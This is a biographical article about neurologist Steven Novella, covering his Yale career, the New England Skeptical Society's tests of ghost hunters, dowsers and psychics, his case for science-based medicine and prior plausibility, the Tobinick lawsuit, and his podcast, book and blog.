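# Steven Novella: Neurologist, Science Communicator and Commentator on Artificial Intelligence

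## Medical training, neurology at Yale and the first skeptics' group

Steven Novella (born 1964) is an American neurologist at Yale School of Medicine and a leading figure in the skeptical movement, a loose network of people and groups who check paranormal, medical and fringe-scientific claims against evidence. He co-founded the New England Skeptical Society in the 1990s and has been its president since. He hosts the podcast The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, writes the NeuroLogica blog and edits the website Science-Based Medicine.

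Novella is a physician who comments on artificial intelligence from outside computer science. People listen partly because his podcast and blog already had a following. His background is also relevant, because anyone asking whether a machine has a mind needs to know something about brains and how readily people misjudge what they see and hear.

### Training and clinical work

Novella grew up in Connecticut and considered law before settling on medicine as a teenager. He earned his medical degree from Georgetown University in Washington in 1991 and stayed in the city for the first year of his residency, in internal medicine. He then moved to Yale–New Haven Hospital, where he finished his residency in neurology in 1995. He also completed a fellowship at Yale School of Medicine, and he became board certified in neurology in 1998. His Yale Medicine profile, *Steven Novella, MD*, lists a second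 certification in neuromuscular medicine, which deals with muscles and the nerves that control them.

The profile lists Novella as an assistant professor in the biographical paragraph and as an associate professor, one grade higher, in the list of titles. The Great Courses Plus' *Steven Novella*, a biography that accompanies his recorded lectures, also gives the lower rank. The biographical paragraph probably predates a promotion and nobody revised it, so associate professor is the better answer. He also appears to be still in practice. Both the Yale profile and the hospital system's listing, Yale New Haven Health's *Steven P. Novella, MD*, list him as accepting new patients, though neither page is dated.

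His clinical work and research centre on headache, particularly migraine. His other interests are mostly diseases of nerve and muscle. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the nerve cells that control voluntary movement die, and the patient grows steadily weaker. In myasthenia gravis, the immune system attacks the junctions where nerves signal to muscles, so muscles tire with use. Neuropathy is damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, which can cause numbness, pain or weakness. The hospital listing also includes epilepsy, stroke and multiple sclerosis.

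In April 2007 Novella, Fuki Hisama, Sulayman Dib-Hajj and Stephen Waxman published a paper on a much rarer condition, "A case of inherited erythromelalgia", in *Nature Clinical Practice Neurology*. Erythromelalgia causes attacks of burning pain, usually in the feet or hands, and Yale Medicine describes it as a disorder in which blood vessels periodically become blocked. The inherited form begins in the nerves, where a mutation alters a sodium channel, a pore that lets sodium into pain-sensing cells and helps trigger their signals. The altered channel opens too easily, so the cells fire when they shouldn't. A case report describes a single patient, so it can't establish how common a disease is or how well a treatment works in general. For a rare genetic disorder, though, it may be the best way for other doctors to learn what to look for.

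### What Novella means by a skeptic

Within months of finishing his residency, Novella was helping to start a skeptics' group. The word "skeptic" has needed explaining ever since, because in everyday speech it means someone who doubts by habit or refuses to be persuaded. On the group blog Skepticblog (2008), Novella admitted that the name was "sub-optimal" and tried to define it in a paragraph.

A skeptic, by Novella's definition, prefers sound conclusions to comforting ones and uses science and reason to test every factual claim, "especially their own". Skeptics accept claims provisionally, in proportion to the logic and evidence behind them. They also study how reasoning goes wrong and how deception works, to guard against being deceived by others or by themselves. The definition ends with "Skepticism values method over any particular conclusion."

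Novella calls this scientific skepticism, a term he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, and he separates it from two older meanings. He describes philosophical skepticism as the view that nobody can know anything. A person who held it would have no reason to prefer a careful experiment to a rumour. Cynicism is a settled distrust that needs no evidence. A scientific skeptic must accept a surprising claim when the evidence for it is good.

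Denialism is harder to distinguish from skepticism, because denialists also say they are only asking for proof. Novella was working on the difference by May 2002, the date of an essay called "Skepticism and Denial" in the index of the New England Skeptical Society's print *Articles*. Writing about people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, he has called denialists "pseudoskeptics". He argues that they imitate the skeptic's doubt but have chosen their conclusion beforehand and distort the process to reach it.

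This distinction is useful but hard to apply to oneself, since few people believe they settled the answer in advance. A more practical sign is whether a person ever changes position. Novella gives an example in NeuroLogica Blog's *Randi vs The Psychics* (2020), his tribute to James Randi, the stage magician who became the best-known investigator of psychics. Randi had expressed doubts about global warming that the evidence did not support, but according to Novella, he was open to learning more and changed his mind.

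Novella also hoped that universities would adopt skepticism as an academic discipline. On Skepticblog he wrote that it would have to include the philosophy of science, logic, the psychology and neuroscience of belief and memory, and some knowledge of how magicians work. When a reader objected that the scientific method was already enough, Novella replied that no other single discipline combined these subjects and put them into practice. His own group's tests lend him some support. Someone who knows how people miscount their successes and how a performer would cheat can design a fair test of a man who sincerely believes he can read minds, but a physicist has no special training for this.

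### A society for Connecticut

In late 1995, Perry DeAngelis, a property manager and friend of Novella's, was leafing through the skeptical magazine *Skeptical Inquirer* at Novella's home. The magazine listed local skeptics' groups, but none in Connecticut. In January 1996, DeAngelis, Novella and Novella's brother Bob founded the Connecticut Skeptical Society. Novella has credited DeAngelis with the idea and said that he himself handled the details. The group later joined with the Skeptical Inquirers of New England and the New Hampshire Skeptical Resource to form the New England Skeptical Society, which registered under that name for tax exemption in October 1997.

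The New England Skeptical Society covered medicine from the first month. Its index for January 1996 lists a piece by Novella on complementary and alternative medicine and one by DeAngelis on rumours of Satanism in Newtown. Novella's article on homeopathy came out that July. By the end of the year, members had also written about Holocaust denial, a haunted cemetery and a UFO convention.

The group began its fieldwork by investigating ghost hunters. Novella recalled in a post for the New England Skeptical Society that this was how he, Bob, DeAngelis and their colleague Evan Bernstein learned to investigate. The most famous of the ghost hunters were Ed and Lorraine Warren, a couple from nearby Monroe who claimed to have looked into nearly 4,000 cases and to hold scientific evidence of ghosts. Novella and DeAngelis examined the Warrens' photographs and videos and found common flash photography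 faults but nothing compelling. The Warrens also agreed to let them watch an investigation but repeatedly put them off with different excuses, so the two skeptics judged the couple's archive without ever seeing them work in a supposedly haunted house. Ed Warren eventually argued that there can't be scientific evidence of a spiritual phenomenon, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had some.

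Another ghost-hunting team had a videotape in which one of its members seemed to vanish. The society borrowed the tape and gave it to a technician, whose equipment displayed the edges of the picture that an ordinary screen cuts off. The full picture showed someone standing next to the camera at the moment of the disappearance. The man who seemed to vanish said he had not disappeared, and the society concluded that somebody had switched the camera off and on again.

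### Ouija boards and dowsing rods

One couple claimed they could operate a Ouija board, which is printed with letters. Users rest their fingers on a pointer that appears to spell out messages from spirits. When the investigators blindfolded the couple properly, they could no longer do it. The blindfold was a useful control because the couple would need to see the letters if they were moving the pointer themselves, but not if a spirit were moving it.

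The couple need not have been cheating. Mind Hacks' *what makes the ouija board move* (2013) describes the ideomotor effect, in which people make movements without realising it. Anyone can reproduce it by hanging a ring or a button from a foot or more of string. The weight begins to swing even when the person holding the string tries to keep their arm still.

The same effect accounts for dowsing, in which people search for underground water or other hidden things with a twig or rod that seems to dip by itself. In *Dowsing in Connecticut*, DeAngelis (1996) described his attempt to test the president of the state's dowsing chapter. The dowser said he would accept only one test, which was to find water on land that a geologist or hydrologist had declared dry and that already had a few dry wells. A hydrologist at Yale told DeAngelis that this test would mean little, since almost all of Connecticut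 has water at some depth. The society then offered to dig ten identical holes, put water in three and cover them all. A guesser would have one chance in 120 of picking the right three. The dowser declined, saying he could sense only flowing water.

Randi had already run a test to which the objection about flow doesn't apply. DeAngelis reports that water ran through one of ten pipes, and 11 dowsers tried to identify which one. Randi first had them dowse the surrounding area, so that nobody could blame the site afterwards, and asked how well they expected to do. They predicted about 80 percent but scored 12 percent, where chance would give 10. DeAngelis doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't check the statistics, but the dowsers fell far short of their own prediction.

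### Screening for the million-dollar challenge

Randi's foundation offered a prize, eventually $1 million, to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal power under agreed conditions. Applicants usually had to pass a preliminary test first, and Novella's society ran these tests in New England. *NESS Participates in Randi Psychic Challenge* (Novella, 2004) describes two applicants, only one of whom was tested.

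That applicant said he could tell people exactly what was on their minds. Novella suggested playing cards, which have a known rate of lucky guesses. The man said that cards and numbers confused him and that he did better with phrases, so they agreed on well-known sayings, with only an exact match counting as a hit. He also asked for and received a few beers to relax him. The investigators wrote forty sayings on separate sheets beforehand. A volunteer whom the applicant had never met picked one at random and concentrated on it, behind a barrier that hid the paper but not the volunteer's face. The applicant wrote down each answer without speaking or asking questions, and a camera recorded the session.

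The pass mark was 25 percent, or five hits in twenty trials. The man had none, either in those trials or in ten further unofficial ones that he requested. Novella acknowledges that because nobody can count all the possible sayings, nobody can calculate the score expected from chance alone. The test could therefore have missed a faint ability, but it was adequate for the ability the man had described.

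The other applicant believed he could influence coin flips. He said he could not choose heads or tails, but over hundreds of flips one side would turn up too often. He also said he needed an unspecified time to warm up and that his powers later wore off. Novella recognised optional starting and stopping, a statistical error in which someone picks out a favourable stretch from a long run of data. Any long series of fair flips contains such stretches. Deciding afterwards whether heads or tails counts as success also doubles the chances of a false positive. Novella and the applicant worked out a protocol that fixed the analysis before the first flip. The man then gave up coins and said he might try computer-generated random numbers instead.

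He had also asked why the foundation would not accept a p-value of 0.05, a common standard in medical research. A result meets that standard if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 percent of the time. Under that standard, about one in twenty applicants with no powers would win the million dollars, at an average cost of $50,000 per applicant.

Believers in extrasensory perception have complained that Randi's thresholds were too high and that strict controls made gifted people uneasy, which weakened their powers. On NeuroLogica Blog, Novella calls the second complaint special pleading, because it gives the power exactly the properties that would prevent anyone from testing it. The complaint about thresholds has more merit, since a contest designed to protect a prize will overlook small effects, and failures in it can't rule them out. Novella replies that no applicant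 passed even the easier preliminary test, and that the case against small effects rests on the published research, in which he finds no convincing evidence of them.

He adds in the same post that most of the claims were for some form of dowsing and that the effect vanished once the dowsers were properly blinded, but he gives no scores for these tests. DeAngelis had called dowsers con artists in 1996, but Novella came to think that most applicants had fooled themselves. The mind reader, who was confused and even apologetic about his score, fits that description. Novella suspected that the challenge itself deterred some frauds, because people who know they are cheating have good reason to avoid a controlled test.

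## Science-based medicine: the idea, the website and the lawsuit

About one useless treatment in twenty will pass a medical trial by luck if the threshold is a p-value of 0.05, the one the coin-flipping applicant wanted. To guard against this, Novella considers how likely a claim was before the test and demands more evidence for unlikely claims. He calls this approach science-based medicine, and on 1 January 2008 he and four other doctors started a website to argue for it.

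### What evidence-based medicine leaves out

Evidence-based medicine, an existing movement for higher medical standards, grades treatments by the quality of the clinical studies behind them, with controlled trials near the top. In a controlled trial, researchers give some patients the treatment and others a placebo or a different treatment, then compare the results. The first post on Science-Based Medicine praised the movement but objected that it concentrated on trial results "to the exclusion of scientific plausibility". The post carries only an administrator's name, but Novella said in a year-end review on Science-Based Medicine (2008) that he wrote it.

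Novella reasons that all the sciences describe the same world, so their findings have to fit together. What chemists and physiologists already know therefore counts for or against a new treatment before anyone tries it on a patient. He uses the term "prior plausibility" for how likely a claim is to be true given what was known before a new study. The less plausible the claim, the more evidence a doctor should want. He illustrates this in a later NeuroLogica Blog post, *In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015), with a spouse who comes home with a dented car and some brown hair on the fender, which is enough evidence to show that the car hit a deer but not that it hit Bigfoot.

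Novella still accepts the principle of evidence-based medicine that even a plausible treatment with a well-understood mechanism needs clinical studies, because many treatments that should work don't. Kimball Atwood, an anesthesiologist and co-founder of the site, wrote in Science-Based Medicine's *Of SBM and EBM Redux. Part I* that the founders chose the name "science-based medicine" only because "evidence-based medicine" was taken. He looked forward to the two terms becoming interchangeable.

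The philosopher of science John Worrall (2007) questioned the high rank of trials on different grounds, finding difficulties in the reasons usually given for the special role of randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. In *Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence*, Ernst (2026) still treats adding plausibility to evidence-based medicine as a proposal, suggesting it as a safeguard and saying that experts have long discussed it.

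### Why one positive trial may mean little

The argument for requiring stronger evidence for implausible treatments is that trials of useless treatments sometimes come out positive, and the less plausible the treatments researchers test, the larger the share of their positive results that will be false. So a positive trial of an implausible treatment is weaker evidence than an equally good positive trial of a plausible one.

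To illustrate the second step, suppose that researchers test 1,000 treatments, with one trial each. The trials have a false-positive rate of 5 percent and 80 percent power, which means they detect 80 percent of the treatments that work.

| Prior plausibility | Treatments that work | True positives | False positives | Chance that a positive result is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 | 8 | about 50 | about 14 percent |
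| 10 percent | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64 percent |
| 50 percent | 500 | 400 | 25 | about 94 percent |

The trials are equally good in every row, and a useless treatment has a 5 percent chance of passing however plausible it is. But when nearly all the treatments are useless, more of them are likely to pass by chance and few effective ones are there to pass, so a larger share of the positive results are false.

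The same arithmetic shows how much more evidence an implausible treatment needs. A positive trial multiplies the odds that a treatment works by 16, which is 80 percent divided by 5 percent. If the prior plausibility is 1 percent, a second independent positive trial would raise the probability that the treatment works from 14 percent to about 72 percent, and a third would raise it to about 98 percent. A negative trial would divide the odds by nearly five.

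David Gorski, a cancer surgeon and fellow founder, points out in Science-Based Medicine's *Plausibility bias* that bias and other shortcomings make false positives in real trials more common than the 5 percent standard implies. If the false positive rate were 20 percent, a positive trial would multiply the odds that a treatment works by only four, raising its plausibility from 1 percent to just 4 percent.

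### Homeopathy and the limits of testing

Homeopaths dilute a substance repeatedly, often until none of its molecules are likely to remain, and claim that the water keeps a memory of it. Novella uses homeopathy as his standard example of a treatment that is implausible rather than just unexplained. In a post on Science-Based Medicine, he distinguishes treatments that existing science gives some reason to think will work from those it gives no reason to think will either work or fail. Beta blockers, for example, lower blood pressure by a known mechanism. There is no particular reason to think they would improve memory in dementia, but they are active drugs and might have undiscovered effects. Homeopathy belongs to a third category, because it could work only if basic chemistry and physics were badly wrong.

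Suppose, again for illustration, that homeopathy had one chance in a million of working. With the trials described above, it would take five positive results in a row to raise the chance to just over 50 percent, and one or two would hardly matter. Harriet Hall, another founder, makes the same point without the arithmetic in SkepDoc's *Evidence-Based Medicine, Tooth Fairy Science, and Cinderella Medicine*, where she asks whether a few ambiguous trials could overthrow a huge body of established knowledge.

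Novella accepts that repeated, rigorous studies could show that homeopathy works, if it does, and says the discovery might deserve a Nobel Prize. Atwood took a stricter view at a 2009 conference, where he said that randomized trials "cannot, by themselves, overturn well-established medical principles", according to *Science-based medicine conference, part 4* (Lippard, 2009). His view has some merit, because multiplying the odds is fair only if the trials don't share the same flaw. Five trials with the same faulty blinding may be worth little more than one. But Novella's position avoids a problem with Atwood's, which is that if no number of trials could ever count against a principle, it would be protected from even the best clinical evidence.

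His position on funding is harder to reconcile with this openness. Marya Zilberberg, a health-care blogger, argued that doctors should approach all treatments with something like equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about whether they work, and that it would be paternalistic to bar research into healing crystals or Reiki. Novella replied in Science-Based Medicine's *Blog Discussion with an SBM Critic* that he had never proposed a ban. He objects to spending public money on highly implausible treatments. He also doubts that homeopathy trials are ethical, since volunteers should have some chance of benefiting.

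If everyone took this advice, nobody would run the trials that might prove him wrong. His best defence is that researchers have already tested homeopathy many times. He says the more rigorous studies tend to be negative and nobody can reliably repeat the positive ones. This is a good reason to stop testing homeopathy, but it wouldn't apply to an equally strange idea that nobody had tested yet.

Zilberberg also argued that much of conventional medicine lacks good evidence, and mentioned an old estimate that only 5 to 20 percent of treatments have it. Novella traced that estimate to a very small survey of doctors in northern England in 1961. He preferred a review by Bob Imrie, in which randomized trials supported an average of 37 percent of interventions and some form of compelling evidence supported 76 percent. The second figure depends on what counts as compelling, as Novella concedes. Even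 if it is right, about a quarter of interventions lack compelling evidence, so if Novella applies one standard to all of medicine, as he claims to, he has to criticize a good deal of ordinary practice.

### Who decides what is plausible?

The main objection to prior plausibility is that it depends on someone's judgement. A correspondent raised this with Novella in 2015, using the example of aliens who really were visiting Earth. Skeptics could keep demanding more evidence based on a gut feeling, and could lower their estimate of prior plausibility whenever new evidence came in, so that the evidence was never enough. The method would then protect whatever scientists already believed.

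David Katz, a physician who promotes integrative medicine, which combines conventional and alternative treatments, made a related objection in a debate with Novella at Yale. He argued that doctors would miss accidental discoveries and deprive patients of treatments that work for unknown reasons. A reader of the website illustrated the objection by asking whether a science-based doctor would have refused to prescribe antibiotics for stomach ulcers if a study had shown that they cured ulcers before anyone knew that a bacterium could cause them.

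Novella says no, because antibiotics are active drugs and an unexpected benefit would be surprising but would not contradict any basic science. Doctors could start using them on solid clinical evidence, and researchers could look for the mechanism afterwards. This seems right, and it answers most of Katz's objection, since a treatment isn't implausible just because nobody can explain it.

The complaint about judgement is harder to answer, and Novella partly accepts it. He agrees that using prior plausibility will lead scientists to wrongly reject more real effects (false negatives). But ignoring plausibility produces more false positives, and with a fixed set of data, reducing one kind of error increases the other. He adds that scientists can't avoid judgement, since they have to decide how serious a study's flaws are and how to weigh conflicting results. Plausibility is clearest at the extremes,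 and he hopes that individual biases will average out when many scientists consider the same question.

Averaging helps only if people are biased in different directions, and a whole profession can share an assumption. The choice of prior also matters a lot when there is little evidence. In the table above, someone who starts at 1 percent will think a treatment probably doesn't work after one positive trial, while someone who starts at 10 percent will think it probably does. After three positive trials, both would be at least 97 percent confident that it works. So the objection is serious for a treatment with one or two small studies, but much less so for one with many good ones. Novella advises people who think scientists have rejected their theory unfairly to produce better evidence.

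### Acupuncture on The Dr. Oz Show

In April 2011 Novella defended this approach on television, in a segment called "Why your doctor is afraid of alternative health". The host was Mehmet Oz, a doctor whom Science-Based Medicine had often criticized for promoting dubious treatments. Novella said that acupuncture does not work. Oz, as Gorski quotes him in Science-Based Medicine's *When Oz met Novella*, found it "very dismissive" to conclude that acupuncture can't be effective because it doesn't fit Western ways of thinking. Novella replied that he had not said it couldn't possibly work, only that it doesn't work when researchers test it.

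The difference matters because Novella does consider acupuncture implausible. If he had argued from that, Oz's complaint would have had some force. But he relied on the trials, and Oz could have answered with better ones. Oz instead said that Western science did not know how to study acupuncture properly.

Novella (2011), in *A Skeptic In Oz*, called this special pleading and compared it to the claim that psychic powers fail when skeptics are present. He noted that Oz had cited scientific studies of herbal remedies, and that acupuncturists had helped design and carry out much of the research that Oz now thought unsuitable. Novella did not object to herbs in principle. They contain drugs, so any one of them might work, and researchers can test it in the usual way. He thought the editing was fair but complained that Oz had framed the discussion and had the last word.

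### The website and its owners

Science-Based Medicine began with five writers: Novella, Gorski, Hall, Atwood and Mark Crislip. In his launch notice, NeuroLogica Blog's *New "Science Based Medicine" Blog* (2008), Novella promised at least one new post every weekday. He said he would manage the site and write once a week, and the New England Skeptical Society would produce and host it. The society still owns and operates the site. According to Science-Based Medicine's *About SBM*, the society relies on individual donations and has no corporate or government sponsors.

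Novella is the executive editor and Gorski the managing editor. *All posts by Steven Novella* shows that he was still writing every week in the autumn of 2026, on subjects including Ebola, brain injuries in football and the use of AI in medical decisions. In an October post he recalled that he and his colleagues had started the site partly to improve the health information reaching the public, the media and regulators, and that they had not expected that struggle to change as much as it did.

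Science-Based Medicine sends guest articles through peer review, but its longtime editors can publish without approval. Under the *SBM editorial policy* (2026), their colleagues may review a post afterwards and, in rare cases, retract it. This lets a small group publish quickly, but they catch some errors only after people have read them.

The best-known retraction was of a review by Hall, one of the founders. In June 2021 she reviewed *Irreversible Damage*, Abigail Shrier's book about transgender adolescents, and wrote that it raised legitimate concerns about the science behind drug treatments for gender dysphoria in children. Novella and Gorski replaced the review with a retraction notice and published their own criticism of the book. *Skeptic* magazine then republished the review. Hall remained an editor of Science-Based Medicine until her death in 2023.

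### Tobinick v. Novella

One post led to almost four years of litigation. In May 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* wrote about Edward Tobinick, a doctor certified in internal medicine and dermatology with clinics in California and Florida. He was injecting etanercept, sold as Enbrel, near the spine to treat back pain, the after-effects of stroke and Alzheimer's disease. Etanercept blocks tumor necrosis factor (TNF), a substance involved in inflammation. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved it for rheumatoid arthritis but not for any of these uses.

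Novella responded on 8 May with Science-Based Medicine's *Enbrel for Stroke and Alzheimer's*. He accepted that a drug like etanercept might plausibly have many uses, but objected that Tobinick's claims went far beyond the evidence. Many of the studies Tobinick cited showed only that TNF was raised in a disease, which could be the body's reaction to the damage rather than its cause. Tobinick had also published results from his own patients, without a placebo group, and reported improvement even in people whose stroke or brain injury was more than ten years old. Novella took this as a sign of a placebo effect, since a real treatment would be unlikely to work equally well at any stage. Patients with lasting disabilities also tend to do better for a while when someone encourages them to try harder.

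Tobinick did have a scientific argument. *Rapid cognitive improvement in Alzheimer's disease following perispinal etanercept administration*, by Tobinick and Gross, described a patient's quick improvement and argued that excess TNF is central to the disease. *Supporting evidence for using Perispinal Etanercept to inhibit TNFα when treating neuropathologies*, by the Australian researchers Ralph and Clark (2015), later defended using the drug for chronic stroke, brain injury and nerve pain. But an intriguing mechanism and some striking cases justify running a controlled trial and can't replace it. A commenter on Strobel's news story *Perispinal Etanercept*, on a website for Alzheimer's researchers, had already complained about the excitement over a single patient.

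On 9 June 2014 Tobinick and his clinics sued Novella, Yale, the podcast's company SGU Productions and the Society for Science-Based Medicine, a separate advocacy group. Their main claim was false advertising under the US Lanham Act, but they also claimed libel and unfair competition, among other things. Novella wrote about the suit that July in *Another Lawsuit To Suppress Legitimate Criticism*, published on NeuroLogica Blog and Science-Based Medicine, and the plaintiffs added that article to their complaint.

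Tobinick said the first post was wrong about his practice as well as his treatment. Novella had called the practice a "one-man institute", but Tobinick said it employed other physicians. He had opened a clinic in Florida without closing the one in California. The post put the cost of one patient's injections at $132,000, but Tobinick said he had charged $71,000. Novella recorded these objections in footnotes in April 2015. He accepted the correction about the clinics but stood by "one-man institute", because Tobinick was the only doctor with a biography on any of the websites.

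Tobinick also objected to Novella's use of his disciplinary record. The newspaper had reported that California's medical board placed Tobinick on probation for unprofessional conduct. He pointed out that the board's 2007 settlement acknowledged studies supporting his treatment for pain from damaged spinal discs. Novella's second article did mention small studies of disc herniation that had conflicting results.

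The Lanham Act claim depended on whether the articles were commercial speech, which in its plainest form is speech that proposes a sale. Courts also consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a specific product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Tobinick focused on motive, arguing that links from the articles led readers to the podcast's website, where SGU Productions sold advertising, memberships and T-shirts. Novella's brother Jay testified that the company made over $200,000 in a year but put most of its surplus back into the business.

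Judge Robin Rosenberg of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected this argument in her *Order Granting Defendant Dr. Steven Novella M.D.'s Motion for Summary Judgment*, signed on 30 September 2015. The articles offered nothing for sale, and the only product in the first one was Tobinick's treatment. The plaintiffs had not shown that Novella drew any personal income from SGU Productions, and Rosenberg held that such income would not have made the articles commercial anyway. She had already dismissed the other defendants, Yale and SGU Productions, because her court had no jurisdiction over them.

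The appeals court affirmed the judgment on 15 February 2017. In *Edward Tobinick, et al v. Steven Novella*, Judge Jane Restani (2017), writing for the court, compared the website to a newspaper, which can sell advertisements and subscriptions without turning its articles into advertising. A group of Intellectual Property Law Professors (2016) had supported Novella on this point, arguing that Tobinick confused seeking profit with commercial speech. The ruling helps other critics who publish on websites that earn money. National Law Review's *No Scrubs Permitted* (2017) called it a rare case of its kind.

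The courts didn't decide whether etanercept works for stroke or Alzheimer's, or whether every statement in the post was accurate. Because the articles were not commercial speech, the appeals court did not need to decide whether they were false or misleading under the Lanham Act. The Florida plaintiffs dropped their libel claims, and Rosenberg struck out the California clinic's under a state law against suits that discourage public debate. To win, that clinic would have had to show that Novella knew he was publishing something false or seriously doubted that it was true. Restani found no evidence of either. Novella had read the newspaper article, the medical board's accusations, many of Tobinick's case studies and the clinics' own websites, and any mistakes he made showed carelessness at most.

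Tobinick also had to pay some of Novella's legal costs. US courts can award attorney's fees in "exceptional" Lanham Act cases, and in 2018 the appeals court upheld such an award to Novella. *Open legal question doesn't preclude fees award* (Tushnet, 2018) indicates that a case can qualify because of how a party litigates it, even when the legal question was open.

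## The podcast, the blog, the books and the courses

SGU Productions, which Tobinick sued along with Novella, makes The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, a weekly podcast that Novella has hosted since 2005. He has also written the NeuroLogica blog since 2007, recorded two lecture courses, and in 2018 published a book with the same title as the podcast. The subjects range from space telescopes to exorcism, but throughout Novella argues that people need to learn how their minds mislead them before they can judge anyone's claims.

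### Neuropsychological humility

Novella calls this idea neuropsychological humility. In a passage of the book quoted in Sloww's *25 Skeptic Concepts from The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe*, he describes it as knowing "all the ways in which your brain function is limited or flawed". Someone who sees a ghost should consider the quirks of the human brain before concluding that spirits exist. Novella pairs humility with metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Humility mostly concerns perception, memory and attention, while metacognition concerns reasoning, including people's tendency to notice the evidence that suits them (confirmation bias) and defend beliefs they are attached to (motivated reasoning).

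*The Skeptic's Guide to the Universe Part 1 of 5* (2019) summarises an example from the book that shows how the two kinds of error can combine. In the 1980s many therapists believed that patients repressed memories of trauma and that hypnosis could recover them. Under hypnosis or guided imagery, a patient would picture scenes the therapist suggested. The brain automatically invents details to fill gaps in memory, a process called confabulation, so the patient could then confidently remember the imagined scene as a real event. The therapist, who expected hidden abuse, took the new memory as confirmation.

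Some patients remembered satanic cults that sacrificed children. Nobody has found evidence that the cults existed, but courts sent innocent people to jail. The patients and therapists need not have been lying, and the patients' confidence did not make their memories more likely to be true. A memory recovered in this way needs support from something other than memory, such as physical evidence or records made at the time. Ordinary abuse does happen and people do remember it, so this doesn't show that any particular memory of abuse is false.

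The book also describes a more dangerous use of the ideomotor effect, which moves Ouija pointers and dowsing rods. The businessman James McCormick made millions selling a modified dowsing rod as a bomb detector. The device did not work and probably led to hundreds of deaths in Iraq alone. A cheap test like the one the New England Skeptical Society offered Connecticut's dowser, with explosives hidden in a few of ten boxes, would have exposed it.

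Novella says that most people overestimate their abilities and that the least competent overestimate them most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. In a passage from *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe* that Showalter (2022) quotes, he tells readers to admit that they have been picturing themselves in the better half of the curve and "inwardly smirking".

The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Suppose everyone who took a test guessed that they had done better than 70 percent of people, whatever their score. The bottom quarter would overrate themselves by more than 55 percentage points on average, and the top quarter would underrate themselves by less than 20. This is roughly the pattern Novella describes, but the weakest people aren't especially blind to their own failings. Their error is larger because they make the same guess as everyone else with lower scores.

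### The book and the lecture courses

Grand Central published the 512-page book on 2 October 2018. Novella's co-hosts Bob Novella, Jay Novella, Cara Santa Maria and Evan Bernstein drafted parts of it, and he rewrote nearly all of their drafts in his own voice. According to Palmer, in *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe*, the book has five sections. The first takes up almost half the book and covers the core concepts in four parts: neuropsychological humility, metacognition, science and pseudoscience, and cautionary tales from history.

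The cautionary tales include N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that scientists claimed to have discovered soon after X-rays. Over three years, a hundred experimenters published three hundred papers on N-rays. The example shows that even trained observers can fool themselves and confirm one another's mistakes.

The second section contains a personal story from each host and a chapter by Perry DeAngelis, who died in 2007. The other sections cover the media, deaths caused by pseudoscience, and applying skepticism in ordinary life, and the final advice is "Don't trust us."

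Most reviewers liked the book, but some were close to its authors. Harriet Hall, Novella's colleague at Science-Based Medicine, called it an "instant new classic" in SkepDoc's *How to Know What's Really Real*. Palmer disclosed that he was a long-time fan who knew all the hosts. He said he would probably have passed the review to someone else if the book had disappointed him, so his praise tells readers little.

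The trade reviews are better evidence. Kirkus Reviews gave *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe* a starred review and singled out the chapter on false balance, the practice of giving two sides equal coverage when the evidence for them is unequal. Publishers Weekly also praised the book, and its review appears among the endorsements on the authors' own page for the book.

Dinerstein (2018) recommended *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe* with one complaint. Novella refuses to accept a miracle as an explanation, but Dinerstein found no similar discussion of the "error term", the part of a result that a statistical model leaves unexplained. He thought the softer sciences often used the error term as a mathematical version of a miracle.

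The Great Courses, a company that sells recorded lectures, produced Novella's courses. The Great Courses Plus lists them as *Medical Myths, Lies, and Half-Truths* and *Your Deceptive Mind*. The first covers the same kind of health claims as Science-Based Medicine. The second is closer to the book because it teaches critical thinking through the ways the mind deceives itself.

Novella seems to have made only two courses. His biography on Science-Based Medicine, which accompanies posts as late as October 2026, mentions no others. His newest book appears to be *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future*, which he and his co-hosts published in 2022.

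### Twenty-one years of the podcast

The podcast began on 4 May 2005 with five hosts: the three Novella brothers, DeAngelis and Bernstein. Rebecca Watson joined in 2006 and left in 2014, and Santa Maria joined in July 2015. Bernstein resigned in June 2026, leaving Santa Maria and the three brothers.

Episodes usually last about 80 minutes. The hosts discuss several news stories, answer listeners' questions and often interview a scientist or another skeptic. They rarely invite people who promote fringe ideas, though Neal Adams appeared in 2006 to argue that the Earth is hollow and expanding. In "Who's That Noisy?" listeners try to identify a sound. In "Science or Fiction" the panel tries to pick out a false scientific claim from true ones, and regularly gets it wrong.

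Novella produces and hosts the show, and some of his blog posts become news items on it. The hosts also return to basic lessons. Episode 1,086, dated 30 April 2026, includes a "Back to Basics" segment on pareidolia, the habit of seeing faces and other images in random shapes, according to the listing on The Skeptics Guide to the Universe's *Skeptics Guide #1059* (2025). A show with an episode every week would have reached about 1,096 by then, so the hosts were only about ten episodes short after 21 years. At the same pace, the total would be around 1,115 in early December 2026.

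The podcast is free. In July 2013 Novella announced it would start taking sponsors and paying members, and he promised to drop the sponsors if 4 percent of listeners joined at an average of $8 a month. Members get ad-free episodes and extra material. Jay became the first full-time employee in 2018, after the podcast passed 3,000 supporters on the funding site Patreon. He said the Tobinick lawsuit had used up money that could have paid for staff earlier. By early 2026 the podcast had more than 7,700 members.

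The Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, an American skeptics' organisation, gave Novella its Balles Prize for critical thinking in 2010 and has elected him a fellow.

### How a NeuroLogica post works

According to Novella's biography, NeuroLogica is a daily blog. He covers neuroscience, general science, philosophy of science and how the media report research. *Archive for August, 2026* (2026) opens with a post about NASA's Roman Space Telescope, which had launched the day before. Novella advised readers to think of a telescope as part of a system of instruments with different strengths.

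When Novella answers a claim, he usually identifies the type of argument first, then quotes it and explains what is wrong. In *Archive for November, 2025* (2025), he spent two days on an article by a writer named Macrae, whom he accused of using classic denialist strategies against climate science. On the first day, he answered Macrae's claim that scientists cannot form a meaningful consensus by saying that Macrae had confused consensus with mere opinion, when scientists base it on all the evidence. On the second day, he quoted and answered Macrae's definition of "post-normal" science, whose conclusions supposedly do not ultimately rest on data.

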